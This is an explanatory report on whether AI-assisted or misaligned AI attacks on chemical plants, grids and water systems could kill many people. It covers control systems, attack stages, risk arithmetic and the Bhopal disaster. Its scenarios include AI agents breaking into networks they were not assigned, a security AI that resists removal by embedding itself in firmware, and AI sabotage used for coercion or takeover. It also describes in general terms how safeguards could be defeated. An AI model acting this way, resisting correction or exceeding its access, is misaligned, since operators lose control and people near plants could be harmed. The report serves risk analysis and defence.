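# Could an AI cause mass deaths by attacking industrial plants?

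## How industrial plants are controlled, and what the scenarios are

Chemical works, power stations and water treatment plants run on small, rugged computers that read temperatures and pressures and open or close valves automatically. The fear that someone could use these computers to sabotage a plant goes back decades. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) traces it to theorists who imagined malicious code that would cause blackouts or explosions. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that had sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, showed that code could do physical damage.

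AI models can now carry out many of the steps of a computer intrusion, and AI agents (models that use software tools to work through many steps toward a goal by themselves) have begun to operate real equipment. Whether such a system, directed by people or acting on its own, could cause a mass-casualty event (here, one that kills dozens of people or more) depends partly on how a plant works, because an intruder with access to a plant's computers may still have much more to do before it could kill anyone.

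### One control loop and its safeguards

A control loop keeps a quantity, such as the pressure in a closed tank of liquid, near a target called the set point. A sensor measures the pressure and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with the set point and sends a correction to a valve. The valve lets in a little more or a little less liquid, the pressure changes, and the sensor measures it again. Each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

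The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and operates valves, pumps and motors. One PLC can serve hundreds of these devices. A human operator watches the pressure on a screen and can change the set point there. The controllers, sensors, networks and operator screens that run an industrial process together form its industrial control system (ICS). The broader term operational technology (OT) covers all the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, including lifts and railway signals.

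The operator mostly relies on the screen to know the state of the tank. A cyber-physical attack, an intrusion into computers that is meant to change or damage something physical, can therefore work in two ways. The attacker can change the commands, which Cary and Cebul call direct manipulation, or falsify the readings so that the controller or the operator takes the wrong action, which they call indirect manipulation.

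Engineers expect control loops to fail, with or without an attacker, so they add other safeguards around the tank. One is a safety instrumented system, a separate control system with its own sensors, logic and valve. Its only job is to bring the plant to a safe state when the pressure passes a threshold that engineers set in advance. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites typically have one. Historically, it had no connection to the rest of the controls. Some newer designs let the two systems communicate, which is convenient, but Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, warn that putting safety systems on the same network as operations greatly reduces the work an attacker has to do.

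Plants also have safety hardware with no computer in it, such as a relief valve that opens when the pressure inside a tank forces it open. Cary and Cebul point out that a mechanical device with no link to the network is not vulnerable to cyber attack and can limit how much destruction an attacker causes. NIST also lists gauges that show the true pressure when the screens are wrong, and valves that a worker can turn by hand, though it notes that the worker may first have to travel to a remote site. Each of these devices guards against only certain dangers. A pressure relief valve, for example, doesn't help if the wrong chemical is in the tank. Engineers call the digital and mechanical safeguards together "layers of protection", and they calculate how rarely all the layers should fail at once.

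### How OT differs from an office network

Office information technology (IT) handles data, and its operators worry most about that data being stolen or corrupted. In operational technology (OT), NIST puts human safety first and protection of the process second, and treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. An office administrator can fix a software flaw by installing an update and restarting the machine, but a plant engineer often can't, because a restart may interrupt a process that has to run continuously. The vendor and the plant must both test the update first, and the engineer has to plan the outage days or weeks ahead, so the flaw stays open in the meantime.

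Operational technology (OT) components commonly last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment. Many older devices have no encryption or password protection, and some run operating systems that the vendor no longer supports. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies warn in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* that such obsolete products raise the risk of severe incidents, even from attackers with little skill.

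OT has been hard to attack partly because it uses proprietary protocols that few hackers know, and because hardly any two sites are alike. A company that makes the same product in two factories may have quite different control systems in each, which Cary and Cebul call a natural barrier to repeating an attack. But ten companies held 67 percent of the global factory automation market in 2019, so parts of an attack may work at more than one site. Security specialists interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach 2026) think AI is now dramatically lowering the barrier. That is expert opinion, and at least one of the specialists works for a security firm.

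The other traditional protection is separation. Engineers often describe a plant's networks using the levels of the Purdue model: sensors and valves at level 0, controllers at level 1, operator screens at level 2, site-wide supervision at level 3, and the business network at levels 4 and 5. In a well-built plant, an intruder has to work down through those levels. But the levels have become less separate, because cheap standard networking gear has replaced much of the old proprietary equipment, and companies want live data from the plant floor and remote maintenance by suppliers. Zhang, Pal and colleagues, in *(Gen)AI Versus (Gen)AI in Industrial Control Cybersecurity* (2024), cite a figure from the automation vendor Rockwell that more than 80 percent of industrial incidents begin with a compromised IT system.

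AI is entering this stack from the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in six other countries, places simple predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and large language models, the kind behind chatbots, mostly in the business network. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Less than a year later, in *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents built on such models change set points at a real air-drying plant in Korea. In 12 of 14 runs, the agents brought the controlled quantity into its target range. Fixed code checked every command first and refused values outside set limits, steps that were too large, and changes made too soon after a person had stepped in. The result is therefore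 much better evidence about agents with such checks than about agents without them.

### Three scenarios

There are three different stories in which an AI system wrecks a plant, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

In the misuse scenario, people decide to attack a plant and use AI as a tool. They might be a state agency that already has the skills or a small group that lacks them. The question is how much more they can do with an AI system than without it, which is called the uplift.

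In the accident scenario, nobody intends harm, but an AI agent damages a plant while pursuing some other task. The agent might be running the equipment. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. The agent might instead be defending the network. In *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, Pogorelec (2026) describes a research agent that reads six counts of network traffic and then decides whether to reboot a live process, a step that plant engineers are wary of.

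An agent could also do damage just by exploring a plant's control network. Assante and Lee note that trying to find out which devices are on the network can disrupt necessary communications or make hardware fail. Something like this seems to have happened without AI in 2014, when a spying program called Havex reportedly set off an emergency shutdown at an industrial plant by mistake.

In the remaining scenario, a misaligned AI, meaning one with aims its developers and users did not intend, deliberately damages a plant while pursuing those aims.

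This division follows Shah and colleagues, who sort AI risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because the remedies differ. They have a further category, structural risks, for harms that no single person or system causes. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, since ordinary testing and safety engineering work well when there is no adversary. That judgement is hard to apply directly to industrial plants, because by severe harm they mean harm to humanity as a whole, and a plant accident that kills fifty people is far smaller than that.

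The International AI Safety Report 2026 categorises the scenarios differently. As IISD (the International Institute for Sustainable Development) summarises it, the report puts unreliability and loss of control together under "malfunctions", which merges accidents with misaligned AI. For a plant it seems better to keep them separate, because a safeguard that stops nearly every accidental error may do much less against an AI that is trying to get around it.

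An agent might knowingly break into a network nobody assigned to it, in order to finish a legitimate task, and cause physical damage there that it did not foresee. This case is hard to classify because the break-in is deliberate, and may well be a sign of misalignment, but the damage is an accident. Since the subject here is physical harm, it makes sense to classify cases by whether the agent foresaw the damage. This case then counts as an accident, while an agent that foresees the harm and goes ahead anyway counts as misaligned AI.

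Another reason to separate misuse from misalignment is that progress on one can make the other worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what people want is also useful to people who want to do serious harm.

### The stages between an intrusion and many deaths

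Assante and Lee divide an industrial attack into two stages. The first is an intrusion, much like ordinary espionage. The second is the slower work of developing, testing and delivering something that affects the physical process. A finer division helps in judging whether people would die, and it must include what happens after the computers stop mattering.

1. Reach the office network. This is ordinary hacking, and there is plenty of evidence about it, from records of real intrusions (some of them with AI) and from tests of AI models.
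2. Cross into OT. Past sabotage cases and laboratory tests bear on this. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports a trial by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI models got from the edge of a network to its control network in just over 16 minutes. The laboratory was an isolated one.
3. Understand the process. An attacker has to learn what each device does in this particular plant. Past attackers have needed as long as seven months on a target before they struck, by Cary and Cebul's account. Stuxnet is the richest case, and tests of AI models on simulated plants are starting to help.
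4. Cause a dangerous physical state. Being able to send commands to a controller is some way short of this, since the process may settle back or an operator may notice. *PLCBench* (2026) is a test of that gap: whether an AI agent that can reach a controller can turn its access into a lasting physical effect.
5. Defeat the safeguards. Here the evidence comes mainly from safety engineering and accident investigations, with a few attacks on safety systems.
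6. Expose many people. This depends on what the plant holds and who is nearby. Only the record of industrial accidents says much about it, and most of that record has nothing to do with hacking.

The items at the top of this list have the most evidence about AI, but success at those does not show that AI can succeed at the ones further down.

Not every scenario begins in the office network. Assante and Lee note that attackers can skip it when a plant has connected its controls directly to the internet. An AI agent that the plant has installed starts inside OT, and its instructions may describe the process in detail. Joo and Kim gave their agents a description of about 45,000 characters. Starting inside OT shortens the path to harm for both an accident and a misaligned AI. An agent can cause an accident through ignorance of the process, but it then has to get past every remaining safeguard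 by chance, while a deliberate attacker can plan for them.

### Disruption, damage and deaths

Reports of "attacks on critical infrastructure" often don't distinguish between three very different outcomes: disruption, where a plant stops or a service fails for a time; equipment damage, where something breaks and needs repair; and mass death, which requires much more than either of the others.

An attack can stop an industrial operation without giving the attackers control of its equipment. In the Colonial Pipeline attack in the United States, criminals held the company's office computers to ransom, and fuel stopped flowing for six days. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attackers never compromised the operational technology (OT), and the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. Stuxnet, by contrast, broke machines. Assante and Lee rank simple disruption as significantly easier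 than manipulating a process in a designed way, so a long list of disruptions is weak evidence that anyone can manipulate a process this way. Sometimes a disruption is even evidence that a safety instrumented system worked, because the system stops the plant, and from outside that looks like a successful attack.

Disruption can still cause harm. NIST describes how losing one communications network could take a large generator offline, set off cascading failures across the grid and eventually affect water treatment. People could die in a long blackout of that kind. They would die from different causes than the victims of a toxic release, and probably over days, with some time for others to help, so it makes sense to weigh the two separately.

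Gartner's *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) predicts that this will happen in 2028 or earlier. This is a consultancy's forecast of an accidental shutdown, not a deadly attack. In the Booz Allen trial, AI models moved physical equipment, which most tests have not required, but this does not show that they could break it.

In NIST's sample table for rating incidents, the highest grade, "high impact", covers both a death and an outage at several sites that takes a day or more to repair. An incident that kills one person therefore gets the same rating as one that kills a thousand.

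## The arguments for and against

People who warn about AI and infrastructure seldom set out the whole case for mass deaths in one place. Assembled from several of them, it has five premises:

1. Software runs plants that hold enough poison or energy to kill many people.
2. Attackers can subvert that software.
3. A shortage of expertise is the main thing that has held attackers back.
4. AI supplies expertise cheaply, at scale and to many attackers.
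5. Some person or some AI system will want the harm.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) comes close to making the full argument. It describes a hypothetical waterworks where falsified readings let contaminants reach the public, and argues that AI could let individuals cause disruption that previously only governments could cause.

Other versions of the argument warn of deaths without explaining how disruption would cause them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, which left over 200,000 people without power for several hours. It then suggests that attacks using AI could be deadly for the billions of people who rely on infrastructure. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* (2026) describes an AI that could carry out an entire attack on critical infrastructure by itself as a potential "superweapon", threatening harm comparable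 to that of nuclear weapons.

Besides the five premises, the conclusion needs a further one, that losing control of a plant's software is enough to kill many people. Much of the disagreement is about this premise. A plant whose software an attacker controls may still have working safeguards, or nobody living nearby.

### Safeguards that software can't reach

Cary and Cebul raise the most serious objection to the idea that whoever controls the software controls the plant: an attacker can't use a network to reach a mechanical device, such as a relief valve, that isn't connected to it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes human operators as a non-digital barrier between attackers and the effects they seek, and as a source of resilience during and after an attack.

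How much mechanical devices help depends on the danger, because each device guards against only some dangers. Unlike a random fault, an attacker can look for a danger that the devices don't cover. The protection that people provide may also be weakening. According to the same 2025 paper, adding AI to critical systems may make them more vulnerable to attack and less able to recover from one.

### Getting in, and getting a chosen result

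Few people dispute that attackers can subvert industrial software. Waterfall Security Solutions, a security vendor, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. The stronger objection concerns what an attacker can learn after getting in.

Someone who attacks a chemical process usually can't practise on the real plant, because a failed trial may set off a shutdown and reveal the intruder. An attack on an office network, by contrast, can be practised on a copy of the same software, where the attacker sees at once whether it worked. Cary and Cebul mention a 2017 attack on a Saudi plant in which the attackers had skill and access, but an error in their own code caused the safety system to shut the plant down, a harmless result they didn't intend.

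The reply is that attackers can rehearse on a model of the plant. Cary and Cebul describe researchers who trained a machine-learning model of a water-treatment testbed using only the testbed's stored operating records. A second program tried settings on the model and found 27 attacks that made a simulated tank overflow. Further tests showed that such attacks also worked on the real testbed.

That is decent evidence that a model can replace some of the missing feedback. But the testbed had no offline mechanical protection, and records of normal operation are a poor guide to how a plant behaves far outside its normal range, which is where people get hurt. An AI agent inside the network could instead watch the live readings and adjust as it went. That would give it real feedback, but it would also give operators more time in which they might notice the attack.

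### Which knowledge is scarce

Attacking an industrial system takes both hacking skills and knowledge of industrial engineering, and few people have both. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, points out that even states with huge resources take years over such attacks and often fail. It argues that AI is about to remove this difficulty by automating the stages that take the most resources, which are reconnaissance and building the attack.

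The objection is that an attacker needs more than general expertise. According to Cary and Cebul, damaging a particular pipeline requires knowing where it sits on the network, which pumps serve it, what it can withstand and what safety features protect it. Textbooks don't contain these details, and an AI model's training data probably doesn't either. A brilliant process engineer who had never seen the plant wouldn't know them either.

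However, much of the knowledge about a site is in drawings, manuals and operating records, which an intruder can steal. Language models are good at working through large numbers of unfamiliar documents, so AI may reduce part of the engineering problem to data theft. The files would still leave gaps, because drawings go out of date and a mechanical safeguard may not appear in any digital record.

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a study by the research organisation GovAI, suggests a different scarce input, the operational capacity to coordinate a wide range of skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. The study considers an attack that does $100 billion of economic damage, which GovAI estimates would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. Every grid cyberattack on record has been more than 10,000 times smaller. The study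 looks at two ways of carrying out such an attack and finds no single technical bottleneck in either.

If GovAI is right, AI that supplies only technical knowledge would make a huge blackout only slightly easier to cause. This is less reassuring about a chemical plant next to a town, because the plant is a single target and attacking it wouldn't take the coordination that a huge blackout would.

### Expertise at scale

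Attacking "at scale" could mean trying the same generic attack on many more plants, or being able to tailor an attack to each one. Cary and Cebul thought industrial sites might vary so much that easily transferred attacks could only disrupt a plant, without destroying anything. Attackers would then have to choose between reaching many sites and doing serious damage at one.

The argument that AI could cause mass deaths depends on AI removing this trade-off by doing the tailoring with little effort. *Superintelligence Strategy* more or less assumes that it will, describing programs that search for flaws continuously, adapt to defences and hit several targets at once. If AI only scaled up the generic part of an attack, it would cause many more disruptions but hardly any more deaths.

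So far the reported attacks look more like the generic kind. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (August 2026) found that recent attacks had caused only limited disruption. In some towns hackers affected water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution.

The best objection to the idea that cheap expertise favours attackers is probably that defenders can use AI too. The 2025 paper on offence and defence predicts that the biggest gains will go to small and medium organisations that are short of money and experts. These organisations run much of critical infrastructure. Participants in a January 2026 workshop expected AI to increasingly help defenders find and patch flaws (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

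This objection is weaker for industrial plants than for office networks. Finding a flaw sooner does little for a plant that can't install the fix until its next planned outage, while an attacker can use a new model on the day it is released. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Axios that AI gives attackers more speed and reach, while old problems such as exposed equipment and difficulty patching remain.

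### Which people would want the harm

Guns, bombs and vehicles are simpler means of killing fifty people than a chemical plant's control system, because they require no process engineering. GovAI similarly argues that an AI that enabled low-skilled people to mount a $100 billion attack on the grid would likely pose more serious risks in other domains.

BlueDot Impact answers that a cyberattack is cheap and that the attacker can deny it and adjust its severity. These points are only partly convincing. Deniability matters to a government, but a terrorist group often wants the credit. Adjustable severity, if anything, gives an attacker a reason to stop short of killing people. Cunningham notes that even small disruptions to infrastructure can have highly visible consequences, so an attacker who mainly wants attention may not need to kill anyone.

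Distance seems to be the better reason to attack a plant over a network. Someone abroad who could never get a bomb near the plant may be able to reach it this way, and if the attempt fails, they can try again without having risked arrest.

States have more of the necessary skill, but they risk retaliation. GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack on the grid, but that the prospect of retaliation or escalation significantly constrains them outside active conflict. It is therefore unclear how AI that made such an attack easier for them would affect the risk. A war would remove much of the restraint on these states.

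Deterrence also depends on the victim knowing whom to punish, and both *Superintelligence Strategy* and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warn that AI could make attacks harder to trace. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four exercises at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's security advisers after a massive cyberattack by an unknown party. The players thought an attack by China would be an act of war that called for an assertive military response. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to contain it. They couldn't do both, and in the first half of the game they didn't know who was responsible.

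*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that terrorist groups may be more willing than states to attack critical infrastructure, because they are less accountable and fear retaliation less. The argument that people would misuse AI this way therefore rests mainly on states already at war, which could manage with modest help from an AI, and on small groups like these, which would need an AI to do nearly all the work.

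### Whether a misaligned AI would want it

An AI system with unintended aims would have few of the usual human reasons to attack an industrial plant, so its motive needs a separate argument. The best-known writing on AI takeover does not address this question.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, considers only whether AI systems could overpower humanity if they tried. He argues that they could, even if they were no cleverer than people. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies could earn money, recruit human allies and develop weapons. Karnofsky doesn't discuss industrial plants, and the closest he comes is suggesting that AIs might infiltrate computer systems worldwide until they could disable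 or control most other people's equipment.

RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also leaves out motive. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, summarises it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, and concluded that this would be very hard but not impossible. They didn't examine sabotage of industrial plants, and chemical manufacturing comes up only as a way to produce powerful greenhouse gases. In the team's view, an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without people.

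That last requirement is also the best reason to doubt that an AI would have a motive. AI depends on people to supply its electricity and chips, and an AI that destroyed power stations might well cut off its own power. This seems a strong argument against the likelihood of a general attack on infrastructure, at least until robots can do the maintenance. Another RAND paper, on robotics, warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

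Vermeer's argument about extinction has little force against the claim that an AI could carry out a deadly attack on a single plant. A chemical works can burn down in one country without affecting servers in another. An AI trying to kill fifty people would need to control one site and stay undetected for a few hours or weeks, but it wouldn't need to outlive civilisation.

An AI might attack an industrial plant to coerce people. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, argued in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), a reply to RAND, that those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. On this view, an AI could cause a disaster at a plant to demonstrate its strength.

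The comparison with the German army is weaker than it looks, because the army had already invaded and could clearly bomb another city. An AI would have to show that it could repeat its attack while its opponents disconnected plants, ran them by hand and searched for its servers.

Sabotage could also be a distraction. Unlike coercion, which works only if the victims know who is threatening them, a distraction works best if they blame someone else. The RAND exercises suggest that the confusion could be considerable. In their storyline, which the designers wrote to study how officials would respond, 26 people die in Los Angeles after an attack on vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. A week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it, with no known motive. Because the deaths are a premise of the game, they provide no evidence about how likely such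 an attack is.

The remaining possibility is that sabotage would be part of a wider bid for power. Karnofsky expects that AIs planning a takeover would mostly behave well and avoid isolated, doomed attacks until they saw a real chance of winning together. If he is right, an attack on one plant is an unlikely opening move, since it would warn everyone, and years without such an attack would be weak evidence of safety. However, a less capable AI might strike early out of bad judgement.

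All of this assumes that AI systems will have such aims. Lawfare, reviewing a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict human extinction, calls their central thesis unproven and dependent on open questions. But AI agents have already attacked at least one target that nobody had assigned to them, the AI company Hugging Face.

An AI might also do the damage without any hostile aim. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) discusses a scenario in which a security AI pursues "perfect security", takes away administrators' access and creates gridlock. People try to remove it but fail because it has embedded itself in firmware and backups. Any resulting deaths would count as accidental, since the AI unknowingly undermines the systems it is supposed to protect.

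### A forecast from 2020

Cary and Cebul made their forecast for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in November 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. Enough time has passed to check part of it.

They expected machine learning to make "good attackers better" but not to help less sophisticated ones. An attacker would still have to write code for obscure protocols, get data out of the plant and place malicious code in the right spots. They had in mind models that a specialist trains on data from the plant, which would even add to the skills required. They didn't anticipate general-purpose language models that write code and explain unfamiliar equipment to anyone who asks.

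This part of the argument has held up worst. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an intrusion in which people with no experience of OT used Anthropic's Claude to do most of the technical work, including planning, working on tools and analysing equipment vendors' documentation. The attackers still failed to breach the OT. Dragos, the industrial security company that reported the case, concluded that commercial AI had lowered the barrier to entry. The novices got further than Cary and Cebul's reasoning would suggest, but failed before the stage that their forecast was mainly about. The forecast now looks wrong about breaking into networks. It hasn't been tested much on physical damage, although AI models did move equipment in the Booz Allen laboratory trial.

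They also expected the most advanced attackers to fail less often and develop attacks faster. The public has no good way to check this, because states don't publish their failures. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop broadly agreed that attackers' adoption of AI had been "incremental, not transformative" up to January 2026, and that both criminals and states still relied on phishing and stolen passwords. That is consistent with a slow start in attackers' use of AI, but AI models have improved a great deal since then.

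Cary and Cebul also expected attackers to use machine learning to generate false sensor readings, realistic enough to avoid triggering the alarms while the plant damaged itself. By 2020 researchers had done this on testbeds, but there seems to be no public case of it in a real attack. Cary and Cebul gave two reasons why the technique might be less effective than expected. The false readings have to stay close enough to normal to avoid triggering an alarm, and falsifying the data at one controller affects only the equipment that controller runs.

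Finally, they thought automation might push human defenders "out of the loop". This has begun to happen in plant operation, for example at the Korean air-drying plant, though only within fixed limits.

### What seven security experts feared

In February 2026 the news site Axios asked seven former senior officials and security experts what a major cyberattack using AI would look like. Their answers, in *The Big One*, were mostly about outages.

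Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, raised the possibility that a state that had already broken into systems critical to food and water might lose control of its AI agent there and accidentally cause an outage. He doubted that a state would cause one deliberately, because the United States would respond, and "not necessarily only in cyberspace". The experts as a group tended to think that accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack.

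The argument from deterrence has an important gap. The threat of retaliation can discourage a government from ordering an attack, but it has no effect on an AI agent that exceeds its orders. A state might keep hidden access to a water system for years as a precaution, and that access becomes more dangerous if software that makes its own decisions is managing it. According to the paper on offence and defence, a larger number of attacks could also raise the chance of an accidental catastrophe.

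The others had different worries. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, feared that adversaries would cut the power and disable the backup systems. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, was most concerned about hospitals. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worried that people would trust an AI too much during a crisis. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expected an attack on a few targets or one industry, since it would make no sense to use the best weapons on everything at once. Jen Easterly, who used to run the US agency CISA, thought AI was scaling up existing weaknesses rather than creating an entirely new risk.

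Only Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was definite, calling an attack on an unprecedented scale "assured", perhaps in one year or in five.

These people are well informed, and their agreement that utilities are vulnerable deserves some weight. But none of them is reported as describing a plant disaster that kills dozens of people on the spot. The 2030 scenario in *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, doesn't include one either. In that scenario, the threat to life comes from hospitals' backup power failing after a nationwide loss of electricity, banking and phones.

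### Putting numbers on it

No one seems to have published an estimate of the probability that an attack using AI will kill dozens of people at an industrial plant. The closest estimate measures harm in dollars rather than deaths. In *Electric grid cyberattack* (2024), Tomes puts the chance of an attack that brings down an entire US grid region and causes $100 billion or more in damage at possibly 0.1 to 1 percent a year. Tomes calls this a subjective guess, and it predates the past two years of AI progress.

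Some AI companies have defined a catastrophic attack without estimating how likely one is. For example, xAI counts an attack as catastrophic if it causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

Methods exist for estimating such risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a risk into how often someone starts a given sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to run to the end, and how much harm results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts, and language models acting as experts, estimated how each quantity would change with an AI's scores on two hacking benchmarks. Those benchmarks test ordinary hacking, so they are a poor guide to whether an attacker could put a chemical process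 into a dangerous state.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) writes the harm that AI adds as a difference:

$$\text{added harm} = N_{AI} \times P_{AI} \times h_{AI} - N_0 \times P_0 \times h_0$$

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance that each succeeds and *h* the harm from each success. The subscript 0 marks the values without AI. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, but the harm from each success stays the same, expected harm quadruples, so AI has added three times the original amount.

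People often reach opposite conclusions from similar numbers because some consider the stages of a single attack and others consider repeated attempts. The figures that follow are illustrative, not estimates. If an attack has five independent stages, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of getting through all five is 0.5 to the power of 5, or about 3 percent. If each attempt has only a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding, but attackers make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 63 percent.

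Both results depend heavily on independence. For the stages, if half of all attackers are experts who pass each stage 90 percent of the time and half are novices who pass each stage 10 percent of the time, the average at every stage is still 50 percent. But the experts get through all five stages 59 percent of the time and the novices almost never do, so the overall chance is about 30 percent, ten times the earlier figure. In the extreme case, where anyone who can pass one stage can pass them all, the overall chance is 50 percent.

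This matters for AI because one capable model could raise an attacker's chances at several stages together. Dependence can also lower the overall probability, possibly to well below 3 percent, if fast, noisy progress through the early stages alerts the operators and makes the later stages harder. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using a Bayesian network, which can account for dependence because the probability of each event depends on which other events have happened.

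Correlation between attempts lowers the chance of at least one disaster. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some general method of attack works on real plants. If it does, each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and otherwise every attempt fails. The average chance per attempt is then 0.1 percent. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 10 percent, compared with 63 percent if the attempts were independent and each had a 0.1 percent chance. If all the attempts must succeed or fail together, it is 0.1 percent.

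The expected number of successes is one in all of these cases. Correlation makes it more likely that nothing happens, but if the method does work, there would be about ten disasters rather than one. Real attacks are more correlated when plants share the same equipment and attackers share the same AI model.

Nobody knows how many attempts to put into such a calculation. The 57 attacks that Waterfall counted for 2025 all had some physical effect, so the count leaves out failed attempts, and it doesn't show how many of the attackers wanted to kill anyone. Attempts also influence each other, which the formula for independent attempts doesn't account for. After a failure becomes public, defenders may fix the weakness, or the next attacker may learn from the mistake.

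## How deadly industrial accidents are, and what plant safeguards prevent

We have more evidence about the harm from each successful attack than about any other quantity in that formula, because plants have failed by accident many times. These accidents show how many people a plant's chemicals or energy can kill once the safeguards have failed. The usual way of calculating accident risk is a poor guide to how hard it would be for an attacker to make all the safeguards fail.

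### Bhopal

The deadliest accident at a chemical plant happened in Bhopal, India, on the night of 2–3 December 1984. More than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticide, escaped from a storage tank while most of the city's million residents slept.

Nobody knows exactly how many people died at Bhopal. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) gives estimates of 3,800 immediate deaths, up to 10,000 in the first few days, and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. *Beyond Belief*, written by campaigners, compares the official count of 1,754 for the first three days with Amnesty International's estimate of 7,000 to 10,000. The figures differ partly because they cover different periods and partly because of the chaos in the city, where eyewitnesses described workers moving thousands of bodies a day. The toll for the first few days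 is the best one to compare with other sudden disasters, and the independent estimates all put it in the thousands.

The plant had equipment that should have prevented the leak or made it much less deadly. A refrigeration unit should have kept the tank cool, but staff had drained its coolant for use elsewhere in the plant. A scrubber, which neutralises escaping gas, had been off for three weeks, and a flare, which burns it, had been out of service for three months. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) reports that a water curtain was also unavailable. The plant was losing money, and *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* describes how management cut staffing, training and maintenance.

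The gas escaped through a safety valve, which keeps a tank from bursting by releasing some of its contents. When the contents are poisonous, the valve protects people nearby only if a scrubber then neutralises the gas or a flare burns it. Even a mechanical device that no hacker can reach may therefore depend on equipment that someone can switch off.

Conditions around the plant made the death toll much worse. Most of the immediate deaths were in a slum right next to it. *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1* reports that the vapour, which was heavier than air, spread along the ground and potentially exposed more than 200,000 people, with the heaviest exposure generally closest to the plant. Residents trying to escape ran out of their homes into the cloud. Hospital staff didn't know which gas they were dealing with, and the city had no system for responding to mass casualties.

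Union Carbide, the American company whose subsidiary ran the Bhopal plant, has blamed sabotage, but Broughton writes that numerous independent sources have disputed this. Even the company's versions involved extremists or disgruntled employees, not hackers, so Bhopal is not evidence of how easily a cyberattack could cause a release. The disaster does show how many people a release can kill, and that most of the safeguards at a badly run plant may already be out of action when an attacker gets in.

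### How rare very high tolls are

Beck (2016), in *The Risk Implications of Globalisation*, lists 105 major industrial accidents from 1971 to 2010 that each killed at least five people. Sorted by death toll, they look like this:

| Deaths | Number of accidents |
|---|---|
| 5 to 23 | 34 |
| 24 to 99 | 50 |
| 100 to 999 | 17 |
| 1,000 or more | 4 |

Half of the accidents on the list killed 33 people or fewer. Accidents that kill dozens are not especially unusual, as the list has 71 with at least two dozen deaths, or nearly two a year. Accidents that kill thousands are far rarer. Of the four accidents in the highest band, only Bhopal was at a chemical plant. The others were the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, a pipeline explosion in Nigeria and the collapse of a dam in China.

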